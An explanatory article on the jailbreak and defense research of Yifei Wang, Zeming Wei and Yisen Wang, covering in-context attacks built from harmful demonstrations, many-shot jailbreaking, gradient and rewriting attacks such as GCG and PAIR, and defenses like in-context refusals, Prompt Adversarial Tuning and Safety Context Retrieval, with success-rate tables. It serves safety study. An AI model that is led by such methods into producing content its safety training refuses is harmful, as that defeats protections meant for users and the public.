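# The joint work of Yifei Wang, Zeming Wei and Yisen Wang on language model safety

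## The three authors, their papers and the ideas they start from

Yifei Wang, Zeming Wei and Yisen Wang are machine learning researchers who met at Peking University. Since 2023 they have published together on the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting their weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. The three authors study how far the prompt, which is all the text a model receives before it answers, can weaken or strengthen this tendency to refuse without changing the weights.

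Most of this work is in two papers. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed an In-Context Attack (ICA) and an In-Context Defense (ICD), which both put example conversations into the prompt. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed how a model can improve its answer to a question after receiving a judgment of it.

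### Careers and interests

Yifei Wang earned a bachelor's degree and a PhD in mathematics at Peking University, finishing the doctorate in 2023 with Yisen Wang, Jiansheng Yang and Zhouchen Lin as advisers. In December 2023 Yifei Wang became a postdoctoral researcher at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, under Stefanie Jegelka, who is also an author of the self-correction paper. The MIT post has since ended, and two 2026 papers, *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (Xie, Wen and colleagues) and *No More K-means* (Guo, Wang and colleagues), list Yifei Wang at Amazon's AGI SF Lab. The first notes that its research was done before the move. The papers are about processing long inputs more efficiently and searching documents faster, rather than safety.

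On a personal page from April 2024, Yifei Wang listed adversarial learning as one of three main interests, along with self-supervised learning (learning from data without labels) and the design of neural networks. Wang's reason for studying adversarial learning was that powerful language models need guardrails against abuse. Wang wanted to know "when existing alignment measures will fail", whether through adversarial attacks or jailbreaks, and how to build models that withstand them. Alignment means fitting a model's behaviour to human purposes. Safety is a small part of Wang's published work. As of February 2026, most of the 43 conference papers listed under *Yifei Wang 0001* in the computer science bibliography dblp deal with self-supervised learning, graph learning and the theory of network architectures.

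Zeming Wei was an undergraduate in Peking University's School of Mathematical Sciences when the work began, and was visiting the University of California, Berkeley, as a student for the autumn when the first paper came out in October 2023. Wei's page, whose latest entry is from June 2025, gives June 2025 as the expected graduation date and lists two of Peking University's elite doctoral programs among Wei's talent schemes. According to the page, Wei's research focuses on interpretability, adversarial robustness and the safety of generative models. Wei was principal investigator on a Beijing Natural Science Foundation grant for testing and defending large AI models, which ran from October 2024 to September 2026.

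Yisen Wang is the senior member of the three and the corresponding author of both joint safety papers. Yisen Wang received a doctorate from Tsinghua University's computer science department in 2018 (Peking University, *Yisen Wang*, 2020). Peking University's current faculty page, *Yisen Wang*, lists him as an assistant professor and PhD supervisor whose research emphases include trustworthy machine learning, self-supervised learning and graph learning.

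### From image classifiers to language models

The collaboration grew out of research on a problem in computer vision. An attacker can change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, and an image classifier will then mislabel it. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images that an attack has already altered. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that solve

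$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, ε the largest change allowed, and L a measure of how wrong the classifier f is. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move, and the outer minimum is the defender's reply to it.

Yisen Wang had worked on adversarial training since at least 2019, with papers on how it converges and how well the resulting robustness carries over to new images. Yifei Wang joined this research as a doctoral student. The first paper by all three was *CFA: Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training*, written with Yiwen Guo for CVPR 2023, a leading computer vision conference. An adversarially trained classifier may resist attacks well on one class of object and badly on another, a difference that average scores hide. CFA adjusts the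 training settings for each class to narrow the gap. Yichuan Mo and Ang Li, the two researchers who later joined the attack-and-defense paper, had a similar background. Mo had led a 2022 paper on adversarial training for vision transformers, and Li had led a 2023 paper on what adversarial examples reveal about the features that classifiers use.

Adversarial training, the remedy from computer vision, did not transfer easily to language models. Wei and colleagues call it "somewhat impractical and ineffective" for them because of the enormous number of parameters and amount of data involved. Most defenses at the time were therefore applied while the model was answering, by filtering or rewording the prompt or adding a safety instruction to it. Putting example conversations in the prompt is a defense of the same kind, since it requires no retraining.

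### The papers

The first version of the attack-and-defense paper listed only the three authors. Li and Mo joined them for the May 2024 version, bringing the total to five. The journal version, Wei, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (TPAMI; DOI 10.1109/TPAMI.2026.3660147). Wei's page listed more than 200 citations for the paper around June 2025. Later papers that cite it include *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) and *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026).

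Wei and Yisen Wang later developed two defenses with other colleagues. Prompt Adversarial Tuning optimises a short protective text in advance, and Safety Context Retrieval looks up stored examples of refusal that suit the incoming request. Yifei Wang is not an author on either paper, but wrote *Are Smarter LLMs Safer?* with Yisen Wang, Li, Mo and Mingjie Li. This preprint examines the trade-off between safety and reasoning ability.

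| Paper | First version | Venue | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context attack and defense, Wei and colleagues | October 2023 | IEEE TPAMI, 2026 | All three |
| Prompt Adversarial Tuning | 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | Zeming Wei, Yisen Wang |
| Self-correction, Wang and colleagues | May 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | All three |
| *Are Smarter LLMs Safer?* | February 2025 | Preprint | Yifei Wang, Yisen Wang |
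| Safety Context Retrieval | 2025 | Preprint | Zeming Wei, Yisen Wang |

Zeming Wei has also published on language model safety without Yifei Wang or Yisen Wang. This work includes a faster version of an existing jailbreak attack, developed with Yihao Zhang, and a method for limiting how much later fine-tuning can damage a model's safety.

### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, some of it toxic. At that stage it will continue a harmful passage much as it would any other. Developers then train it for safety by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, or by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, until it declines harmful requests such as those for help with a crime. Wei and colleagues think it idealistic to expect this training to remove every chance of a harmful answer, because natural language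 is complex and the training data contains toxic material.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are templates: a person writes a persuasive instruction or a fictional scene and attaches the harmful request to it. Templates are cheap and need no access to the model's internals, but their wording is fixed. Other attacks use a program that revises the input again and again until the model complies, which can take hundreds of passes through the model. Three automated attacks of this second type recur as tests in the group's work:

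- GCG adds a string of characters to the request and improves the string using the model's gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the output.
- AutoDAN refines a whole prompt with a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines candidates and keeps the most successful.
- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request in light of the target model's replies.

GCG needs white-box access, meaning the attacker can inspect the model's internals. Wei and colleagues class AutoDAN as white-box too, because it uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. PAIR is black-box because it uses only the model's replies. An attacker can also use GCG as a black-box attack by preparing the string on models they can inspect and then trying it on one they can't. The distinction matters when judging a defense, because an attacker with white-box access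 can optimise against the defense itself, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

### In-context learning

The attack and the defense of 2023 both rest on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list three English words, each followed by its French translation, and end with a fourth English word. A capable model will supply the French for the fourth, although nobody has changed its weights or told it that the task is translation. In the notation of Wei and colleagues, the prompt is the sequence

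$$[x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{new}}]$$

in which each x is an input, each y the matching output, and the model has to produce the output for the last input. Each pair is a demonstration, or shot, so a prompt with k = 5 contains five shots. The number of shots has a ceiling, because every model has a context window, a maximum length of text it can take in at once. The smaller open models in the 2023 paper had windows of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for 10 to 15 of the paper's harmful demonstrations.

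The 2023 paper used demonstrations to shift how safely a model behaves in general, whereas most earlier research on in-context learning had tried to improve performance on one task, such as classifying text. The cases demonstrated could therefore concern subjects unrelated to the request that followed them. The attack uses demonstrations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests, and the defense uses ones in which it refuses.

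Both depend on somebody supplying suitable responses beforehand. Wang and colleagues treat this as a limitation and cite the group's own defense, which uses safe examples chosen by people. Good example answers may be hard to find for questions that are vague or need expert knowledge. Self-correction doesn't need them. The prompt instead holds the model's earlier attempts at the same question, good or bad, each with a score, so the pair (x, y) becomes a triple (x, y, r), where r is the score. Developers use data in the same form to train models on human preferences, so Wang and colleagues call the process in-context alignment. The scores steer the next answer without changing the model's weights.

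### How the papers measure attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A defense that lowers the rate from 40% to 10% blocks three quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded. The requests come from standard collections. AdvBench contains about 500 harmful requests. HarmBench, a newer set for comparing attacks, also covers copyright violations and requests with a supporting passage of context.

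Researchers also need a way to decide which answers count as harmful. The simplest method searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This is quick but crude, since a model can avoid those phrases and still give a harmless answer. For AdvBench, Wei and colleagues used both the phrase search and a language model that HarmBench's developers had fine-tuned as a judge, and had people settle the cases where the two results differed. For HarmBench, they used only the judge model, for consistency with the published results of other attacks.

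These choices affect the numbers considerably. Without an attack, the four main models in the 2023 paper gave harmful answers to at most 1% of AdvBench requests, but to between 3% and 19% of HarmBench requests. GCG succeeded against Vicuna, an open chat model, on 95% of AdvBench requests in the paper's own runs, while HarmBench's published figure for the same attack and model is 66%. A success rate is therefore best compared with others that use the same requests, judge and attack settings, and small differences between papers mean little.

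The main experiments of 2023 used the June 2023 release of GPT-4 and versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen with about seven billion parameters each. The self-correction paper tested social bias on Vicuna and Llama 2 at the same size. As of late 2026, all of these models are several generations behind the leading systems, so the percentages cannot serve as estimates for current models.

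## How the same kind of example can weaken or strengthen safety

The attack (ICA) and the defense (ICD) both place k demonstrations, each a harmful request with a response, in front of a new request. The responses comply in ICA and refuse in ICD. Because the format is otherwise the same, Wei and colleagues could explain both methods with a single theory.

### The two procedures

To use ICA, an attacker needs a set of harmful requests paired with answers that comply. The requests don't have to be on the same subject as the target request, so one set works against many requests and many models. The attack takes a single pass through the model, while Wei and colleagues estimate that a 100-step GCG attack takes about 1,500 times as much computation. Because the demonstrations are ordinary prose, they also get past perplexity filters, which block prompts whose wording a language model rates as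 very improbable. In an early version of the paper, such a filter cut GCG's success rate against Vicuna from 95% to 0% and left ICA's results unchanged.

The demonstrated answers have to contain actual harmful content. When the researchers replaced them with a single sentence of agreement, the model answered with a similar sentence and then stopped.

In ICD, the developer adds the demonstrations. The developer pairs harmful requests with the refusals a safety-trained model gives when it isn't under attack, and inserts these pairs before every user's message. One or two pairs made several other attacks succeed less often, though by very different amounts. The developer doesn't need access to the model's weights or have to change the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

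### The mixture theory

Why should a few examples on unrelated subjects change whether a model refuses? Wei and colleagues treat the model as a blend of two probability distributions over text:

$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda) P_S$$

P_H is the distribution of a model that answers harmfully, and P_S is the distribution of a safe one. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the harmful distribution before the model has read any demonstrations. In this theory, a safety-trained model has a small but nonzero λ. Each answer also has a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and R_P(p) is the average score of the model's answers to a prompt p.

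The theory rests on three assumptions:

1. Both distributions give a harmful request the same probability, whatever text came before it. Requests therefore carry no evidence about which distribution is at work, and only responses do.
2. Within each distribution, a response depends on the request it answers and on nothing earlier in the prompt.
3. A harmful response is at least e^Δ times as probable under P_H as under P_S, and a refusal is at least e^Δ times as probable under P_S as under P_H. The number Δ, which is greater than zero, measures how clearly one response tells the two distributions apart.

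Take a harmful request q, a set D_H of k harmful demonstrations and a tolerance ε. The theorem states that the model's answers come within ε of the harmfulness of P_H, or R_P([D_H, q]) ≥ R_{P_H}(q) − ε, as soon as

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\,\ln\frac{2}{\lambda\,\varepsilon}$$

For a set D_S of k refusals, the answers are at most ε more harmful than those of P_S, or R_P([D_S, q]) ≤ R_{P_S}(q) + ε, as soon as

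$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\,\ln\frac{2}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}$$

The proof amounts to updating the odds between the two distributions again and again, as in Bayes' theorem. The odds of harmful to safe start at λ to 1−λ. Each request leaves them as they are, by the first assumption. Each harmful response multiplies them by at least e^Δ, by the third, and the second assumption lets these factors multiply without interfering with one another. After k harmful demonstrations the odds are therefore at least

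$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\, e^{k\Delta}$$

while each refusal would have divided them by e^Δ or more. The model then answers the final request with a blend of P_H and P_S at the updated odds. Wei and colleagues show that the remaining distance from P_H is at most (2/λ)e^(−kΔ), and solving for the k that makes this equal to ε gives the first bound. Since λ enters only through its logarithm, a model with a λ ten times smaller needs just 2.3/Δ more harmful demonstrations. This is the theory's explanation of why a few can be enough.

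### A worked example

Suppose Δ = 1, so each response is about 2.7 times as probable under its own distribution as under the other. Let λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. The attack bound is ln(2/0.0005) ≈ 8.29, or nine harmful demonstrations. The defense bound is ln(2/0.0495) ≈ 3.70, or four refusals.

If every harmful response multiplies the odds of the harmful distribution by exactly e, the model changes very little at first and then switches quickly. The weight on that distribution climbs from 1% to 17% after three demonstrations, 60% after five and 97% after eight.

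This model would meet the tolerance of 0.05 even without the four refusals. With no demonstrations, it puts a weight of 1% on the harmful distribution, so its answers are on average at most 0.01 more harmful than those of P_S. The defense bound therefore becomes informative only if a jailbreak has first raised λ. If a jailbreak had raised it to 0.99, for instance, the developer would need nine refusals, as many as the attacker needed harmful examples before. However, the theorem has no separate term for such a jailbreak, so it can't be used to predict how far a given attack raises λ or how well ICD would then work.

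### Refusals against compliance

Putting both kinds of demonstration in one prompt is a more direct test. If all responses are equally distinctive, one refusal should cancel one harmful answer. Wei and colleagues tested this on Vicuna, with the refusals first, where a developer would insert them, and the attacker's demonstrations after them. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Refusals | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 harmful | 10 harmful |
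|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

The results roughly fit the theory. Ten harmful demonstrations against two refusals should work like eight with no defense, which would put the attack's success rate between 45% and 87%. The measured rate is 56%. Five against two should work like three with no defense, which would put the rate between 8% and 45%, and the measured rate is 36%.

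The second refusal's small effect is harder to explain. Against ten harmful demonstrations, the first refusal lowered the success rate by 28 points and the second by only 3. Under the theory, two equally distinctive refusals each divide the odds by the same factor. The success rate is an average over many requests and need not track the odds for any single request, but a gap this large suggests that the second refusal gave the model little new information.

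The effect of the first refusal also varies between experiments. In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, which introduced the group's first follow-up defense, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that one refusal lowered the success rate of a five-demonstration ICA on Vicuna from 56% to 30%. In the contest above, the success rate fell from 45% to 38% with the same numbers of demonstrations.

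### How many demonstrations ICA needs

The title of the 2023 paper promises attacks with "only few" demonstrations. Whether that is fair depends on the model. These are the paper's attack success rates on AdvBench, with a dash where the demonstrations did not fit into the context window or the researchers reported no result:

| Harmful demonstrations | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
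| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

Five demonstrations got nearly half of the harmful requests past Vicuna and Qwen but had almost no effect on GPT-4, where the attack succeeded 46% of the time with 10 demonstrations and 81% with 20. On HarmBench, the success rate against GPT-4 rose from 11% with no attack to 12% with 5 demonstrations, 32% with 10 and 65% with 20. Each demonstration includes a complete answer, so 10 or 20 of them make a long prompt. The word "few" therefore describes ICD, which uses one or two refusals, better than it describes the attack on GPT-4, the strongest model in the study.

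GPT-4's results have the shape the mixture theory predicts, with little change at first, then a steep rise and a plateau. Qwen's results fit less well. The attack's success rate jumped to 43% with five demonstrations, but the next ten added only 12 points. The theory can explain this only if even a model following the harmful distribution alone would give harmful answers to little more than half of the requests.

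Wei and colleagues also compared ICA, using as many demonstrations as would fit, with HarmBench's published results for other attacks. Across five open models, ICA had an average success rate of 59.8%, compared with 58.8% for GCG and 42.6% for PAIR. The one-point lead over GCG is too small to be meaningful, but ICA, unlike GCG, did not need access to the models' internals. On GPT-4, ICA's lead over PAIR was larger, at 65% to 39%.

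### Conflicting results on Llama 2

The 58% success rate on Llama 2 is the least certain of these numbers. Mo and colleagues measured 0% for ICA on the same model, partly because they used five demonstrations instead of ten. Wei and colleagues had found 12% with five, so the two papers differ by 12 points at the same number of demonstrations. On Vicuna and GPT-4, also with five demonstrations, Mo and colleagues measured higher rates than Wei and colleagues (56% versus 45% on Vicuna, and 10% versus 1% on GPT-4).

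Two versions of the attack-and-defense paper differ even more. An early version, by Wei, Wang and Wang alone, reported that attacks with ten demonstrations succeeded 5% of the time on Llama 2, using the same set of requests. The later version, with five authors, reported 58%. The rate for Vicuna also rose, from 64% to 87%. Between the versions, the group enlarged its pool of demonstrations from 10 harmful requests to 20 and adopted HarmBench's judge model. Either change could have affected the rates, and so could the answers used in the demonstrations. Both versions report the average of three random selections without the spread, so readers can't tell how much the result depends on which examples an attacker picks.

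Outside the group, Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning Can Re-learn Forbidden Tasks* that Llama models stayed safe even with many harmful examples. The evidence that ICA works on Vicuna is solid, but its success on Llama 2 depends on details that the published results do not isolate. Current models also differ widely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that harmful demonstrations led some models to give misaligned answers even to unrelated questions, while several others answered no worse than when they were given the same text as documents.

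### From a few examples to hundreds

In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, in which Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested a much longer version of the attack. They filled the prompt with up to several hundred harmful demonstrations, which larger context windows had made possible. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five demonstrations never worked on the tasks they tested, while 256 worked consistently. For requests about weapons, disinformation and similar misuse, the success rate was still rising when the prompt reached about 70,000 tokens. On a simpler test, yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 demonstrations were enough for the attack to work on every model they tried, including GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

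Yifei Wang commented that month that the new attack "simply extends" ICA from 5 shots to 256. This describes the procedure accurately. Anil and colleagues present their method as an extension of few-shot jailbreaking, which they credit Rao and colleagues with proposing and Wei and colleagues with studying in short prompts. They also name ICA when describing earlier work. They added measurements of how the attack strengthens as the prompt gets longer and how safety training affects that growth.

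They also qualified the claim that the demonstrations can be about anything. The attack failed when the target requests concerned deception and all the demonstrations concerned discrimination. Demonstrations from every category except deception worked as well as demonstrations about deception. The mixture theory does not account for this because it includes only two possibilities, a model that is harmful in general and one that is safe in general. A narrow set of demonstrations is also compatible with a third, a model that complies on one subject and refuses on the rest.

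The growth itself followed a power law. For n demonstrations, Anil and colleagues measured the average negative log-probability of a harmful response, a quantity that falls as the response becomes more likely, and found that

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful response}\mid n)\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

where C sets the starting level, α the speed of learning from the prompt, and K the floor that the curve approaches. The mixture theory predicts an exponential approach instead, in which every additional demonstration removes a fixed share of the remaining distance. Under a power law, it takes a doubling of the number of demonstrations to remove a fixed share. With Δ = 1, going from 10 demonstrations to 20 would shrink the distance about 22,000 times under the exponential rule. With an illustrative α of 0.5, the power law would shrink it by less than a third.

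Fine-tuning changed C but left α largely alone. This was true of ordinary safety training, both with example answers and with rewards, and of training by Anil and colleagues specifically on harmless responses to attacks of up to ten demonstrations. The trained models were safer against short attacks, but each further demonstration helped the attacker about as much as before, so an attacker with enough room in the prompt could offset the training by adding more. Anil and colleagues conclude that existing training works against the short attack that Wei and colleagues had studied but fails against the long one. Limiting prompt length would help but would make the model less useful. ICD did not stop the long attack either. Against 205 demonstrations, it lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%, about what one would expect if each refusal cancels only a few harmful examples.

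### Does the power law refute the mixture theory?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the two kinds of curve against each other. They derived their formula from the same idea of updating odds between distributions, but theirs allows the model to learn more from some examples than others, and it estimates the starting weights from the data. They fitted this formula, the power law and two other curves to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on tasks that included a many-shot jailbreak. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between the curves were not statistically significant. On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian formula was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%.

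A power law over a few hundred examples therefore doesn't disprove the idea of a mixture in general, but it is evidence against the simple version with one fixed Δ. Arora and colleagues also don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners, since curves with no Bayesian basis fitted equally well.

They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the starting weight of harmful behaviour, but enough demonstrations still raised it to its ceiling. In the terms of Wei and colleagues, training had reduced λ and left P_H intact. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that training raises the number of demonstrations an attack needs without preventing it, although the two accounts differ on the size of the increase. In the mixture theory, a smaller λ adds a fixed number of demonstrations, whereas under the power law a higher C multiplies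 the number needed, so the same training would give far more protection.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* explains the effect without a mixture, proposing that reading a harmful demonstration shifts the model's internal state much as a step of fine-tuning on that example would. The paper tracks the internal representation of one harmful request in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. After one demonstration, the representation lay among those of other harmful requests. After 16, it lay among those of harmless ones, and the positions for 2, 4 and 8 fell in order between them. A steadily growing weight on P_H could produce the same drift, so the measurement doesn't show which account is right. The paper's main formula also divides the combined effect of the demonstrations by their number, so as written it gives an average step and does not explain why more demonstrations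 push the model further.

The accounts do differ on the position and strength of a refusal. The 2026 paper places a single refusal after the user's request and argues that it can outweigh many harmful examples, because safety training has tied a wide range of harmful requests to a narrow set of refusals. Wei and colleagues had mentioned the possibility of placing refusals after the conversation, but their theory gives no reason to do so, because it multiplies the same factors regardless of the order of the demonstrations.

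## How well the defenses work, from fixed examples to retrieved ones

How much protection ICD gives depends mostly on the attack, and on whether the attacker could prepare for the defense.

### ICD against different attacks

Wei and colleagues tested ICD with AdvBench requests. For transferred GCG, they prepared the attack string on other models. For the two white-box attacks, they optimised the prompt with the refusals in place, so those tests are adaptive. The table gives the attack success rate without a defense and with two refusals.

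| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG | 60% → 4% | 21% → 0% | 35% → 21% | 1% → 0% |
| PAIR | 59% → 48% | 26% → 2% | 43% → 12% | 20% → 2% |
| Adaptive GCG | 95% → 75% | 38% → 20% | 63% → 24% | – |
| Adaptive AutoDAN | 91% → 81% | 54% → 27% | 55% → 23% | – |

On Vicuna, ICD stopped nearly all the transferred GCG attacks but few of the others. A transferred GCG string is fixed, so adding any text before it might make it fail. PAIR keeps rewriting its requests, so it doesn't depend on one fragile string. That fragility can't fully explain ICD's success against GCG, though, because self-reminder, an older defense that adds a safety instruction to the system message, also changes the prompt but lowered the attack's success rate only to 39%.

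The second refusal helped more on Llama 2 than on Vicuna. Under the PAIR attack, the first refusal lowered the success rate on Llama 2 from 26% to 16%, and the second lowered it to 2%. On Vicuna, the rate was still 51% after the first refusal and 48% after the second.

### Why the group's papers disagree about GCG

Papers by members of the group report success rates of 75%, 12% and 4% for GCG against Vicuna protected by ICD. Without the defense, the rates are all between 92% and 95%, so the difference comes from how the papers tested the defense.

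The 75% is the adaptive result in the table above. The 12% comes from Mo and colleagues, who used a single fixed refusal and assumed that the attacker did not know about the defense, so the attack string was optimised for a prompt without the refusal. The 4% is from the group's self-correction paper, which used ICD as a baseline and does not describe its GCG attack as adaptive. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain the gap between 75% and 12%, because Mo and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which tends to raise the rate. Most plausibly, ICD works well against GCG strings optimised for prompts without it, but loses most of that advantage on Vicuna once an attacker takes it into account.

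The AutoDAN results look even more contradictory because the papers tested different attacks with that name, published by two research teams. The first paper used the one with a genetic algorithm and found 81%, while Mo and colleagues used the one that relies on gradients and found 0%. The PAIR tests differed as well. Mo and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the requests over five rounds and found a success rate of 28% with ICD, whereas Wei and colleagues used 20 rounds, with the target model as its own attacker, and found 48%.

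### Does ICD make a model less useful?

Wei and colleagues describe ICD as harmless to ordinary use. With two example refusals, GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, which rates answers to multi-turn questions out of 10, rose from 8.89 to 9.24, while Vicuna's fell from 6.68 to 6.59. On GLUE, which tests language understanding, GPT-4 gained 1.3 points and Vicuna lost 0.5. Answers took at most 2% longer.

Mo and colleagues later got worse results. With ICD, Llama 2's MT-Bench score fell from 6.75 to 5.98, and GPT-4's fell from 9.32 to 6.67. GPT-4 also lost more than eight points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The two papers report opposite effects on GPT-4. Mo and colleagues used one fixed refusal, while Wei and colleagues drew theirs at random, but Mo and colleagues don't investigate whether this caused the difference. In their tests, Self-reminder lowered GPT-4's MT-Bench score even further,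 to 6.28, so the loss may be related to how they applied the older defenses.

Another reason for caution about their baselines is that, on Vicuna, the five success rates they report with Self-reminder are identical to those with no defense, although Wei and colleagues had found that Self-reminder helped on the same model. ICD has also not been shown to be harmless. Neither paper measured how often the added refusals lead a model to turn down innocent questions that merely sound dangerous, which is the side effect one would most expect.

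### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

People choose the protective text in ICD, while Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) uses a program to search for it. PAT borrows the main idea of adversarial training, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only a 15-token prefix that the developer puts before each user's message.

The training material consists of 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary questions that people had typed into the search engine Bing. Each harmful request q comes with two target answers, the beginning of a compliant one and a refusal. Each ordinary question b comes with a normal answer. The program also keeps an attack string a of 20 tokens, which it attaches to the harmful requests, and the protective prefix d. The loss measures how improbable a target answer y is after a prompt x:

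$$L(x,y) = -\log p(y\mid x)$$

The program then repeats two steps for 100 rounds:

1. It holds the prefix fixed and changes the attack string to make compliance more probable:

$$a \leftarrow \arg\min_{a} \sum_i L\big([d, q_i, a],\, y_i^{\text{comply}}\big)$$

2. It holds the attack string fixed and changes the prefix to make refusals of harmful requests, and normal answers to ordinary ones, more probable:

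$$d \leftarrow \arg\min_{d}\ \alpha \sum_j L\big([d, b_j],\, y_j^{\text{normal}}\big) + (1-\alpha) \sum_i L\big([d, q_i, a],\, y_i^{\text{refuse}}\big)$$

Without the first term in step 2, a prefix that made the model refuse everything would be a perfect solution. The number α sets the balance between safety and usefulness, and a smaller α favors safety. Text cannot change by tiny amounts as weights can, so neither step finds an exact minimum. The program uses the search procedure of GCG, which uses gradients to pick 256 promising replacements for each token. It tries 512 candidate strings built from them and keeps the best. After the last round, the developer discards the attack string and keeps the prefix, which looks like garbled text.

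Mo and colleagues tested the prefix against five attacks: GCG, the gradient-based AutoDAN, ICA, PAIR and TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several rewrites at once. On Vicuna, the average success rate fell from 70.8% to 1.8%, compared with 16.8% under ICD. On Llama 2 it fell from 32.6% to 0.8%, but ICD lowered it to 1.2% and Self-reminder to 1.4%, so safety alone gives little reason to prefer PAT there. Its advantage is that the MT-Bench score stayed at 6.78, about the same as without a defense.

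A prefix optimized on two sizes of Vicuna also protected models whose weights the researchers could not see. PAIR's success rate fell from 63% to 5% against GPT-3.5 and from 34% to 2% against GPT-4. MT-Bench scores fell slightly, by 0.33 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.55 for GPT-4. The prefix also helped against harmful requests encoded in Base64, a way of writing text as strings of letters and digits. Against GPT-3.5, these requests succeeded 32% of the time without a defense, 27% with ICD and 2% with PAT. Mo and colleagues suggest that a prefix in no particular language carries over better to unusual forms of writing than refusals in plain English do.

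### When the attacker knows the defense

The main PAT results assume that attackers know neither the prefix nor the protected model's parameters. Mo and colleagues argue that resisting an attacker with full knowledge is too demanding to be a practical goal. Developers can keep a prefix private, but it is short, the same for every user, and useful to an attacker as soon as it leaks.

When attackers had access to both the defense and the model, GCG's success rate against Vicuna rose from 1% to 23%, and AutoDAN's rose from 5% to 37%. Both rates were still far below the 92% and 72% measured without the defense. On Llama 2, no adaptive attack succeeded more than 15% of the time.

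These defenses protect less against stronger attacks. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), which Zeming Wei co-wrote, includes ICD and PAT among its baseline defenses. When the attacker optimised through the complete defended system, the deterministic defenses tested, which treat the same prompt the same way every time, had almost 0% robustness. The paper counts only answers with recognisable refusal phrases as robust, so it may class some harmless answers as failures. Even so, the result suggests that the 75% for ICD and the 23% for PAT reflect how limited those particular attacks were and are not upper limits. Adaptive attackers have also repeatedly defeated image-classifier defenses that only clean or screen the input.

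### Safety Context Retrieval

A fixed defense can also fail against new kinds of jailbreak, which keep appearing. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this with Skeleton Key, an attack that first gets the model to accept new rules for its own behaviour and then makes the harmful request. ICD lowered the attack's average success rate on three newer open models only from 53.4% to 40.6%. On one of them, Qwen 2.5, the rate rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. Replacing the standard refusals with refusals of a different jailbreak did no better, with an average of 42.5%.

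Refusals of the same attack worked much better. With four of them in the prompt, the success rate fell below 10% on average across the three models. Safety Context Retrieval (SCR) is a system for finding such examples automatically:

1. The developer fills a pool with 50,000 safety contexts, each a plain harmful request and a refusal.
2. When somebody identifies a new jailbreak, the developer applies it to a batch of harmful requests, pairs the results with refusals from a safe model, and adds them to the pool. The experiments used 100 additions per attack.
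3. For each incoming message, a retrieval model converts the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the stored requests with the most similar vectors. The system inserts the closest few, usually four, into the prompt with their refusals.

All messages, including harmless ones, go through the third step. The table shows average attack success rates on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, each with seven or eight billion parameters. In the last three rows, the pool already contained examples of the attack. The translation attack puts requests into Marathi, and ReNeLLM hides them in a task such as completing code.

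| Attack | No defense | Self-reminder | ICD | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG | 34.9% | 11.0% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| ICA, 50 demonstrations | 45.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PAIR | 33.3% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
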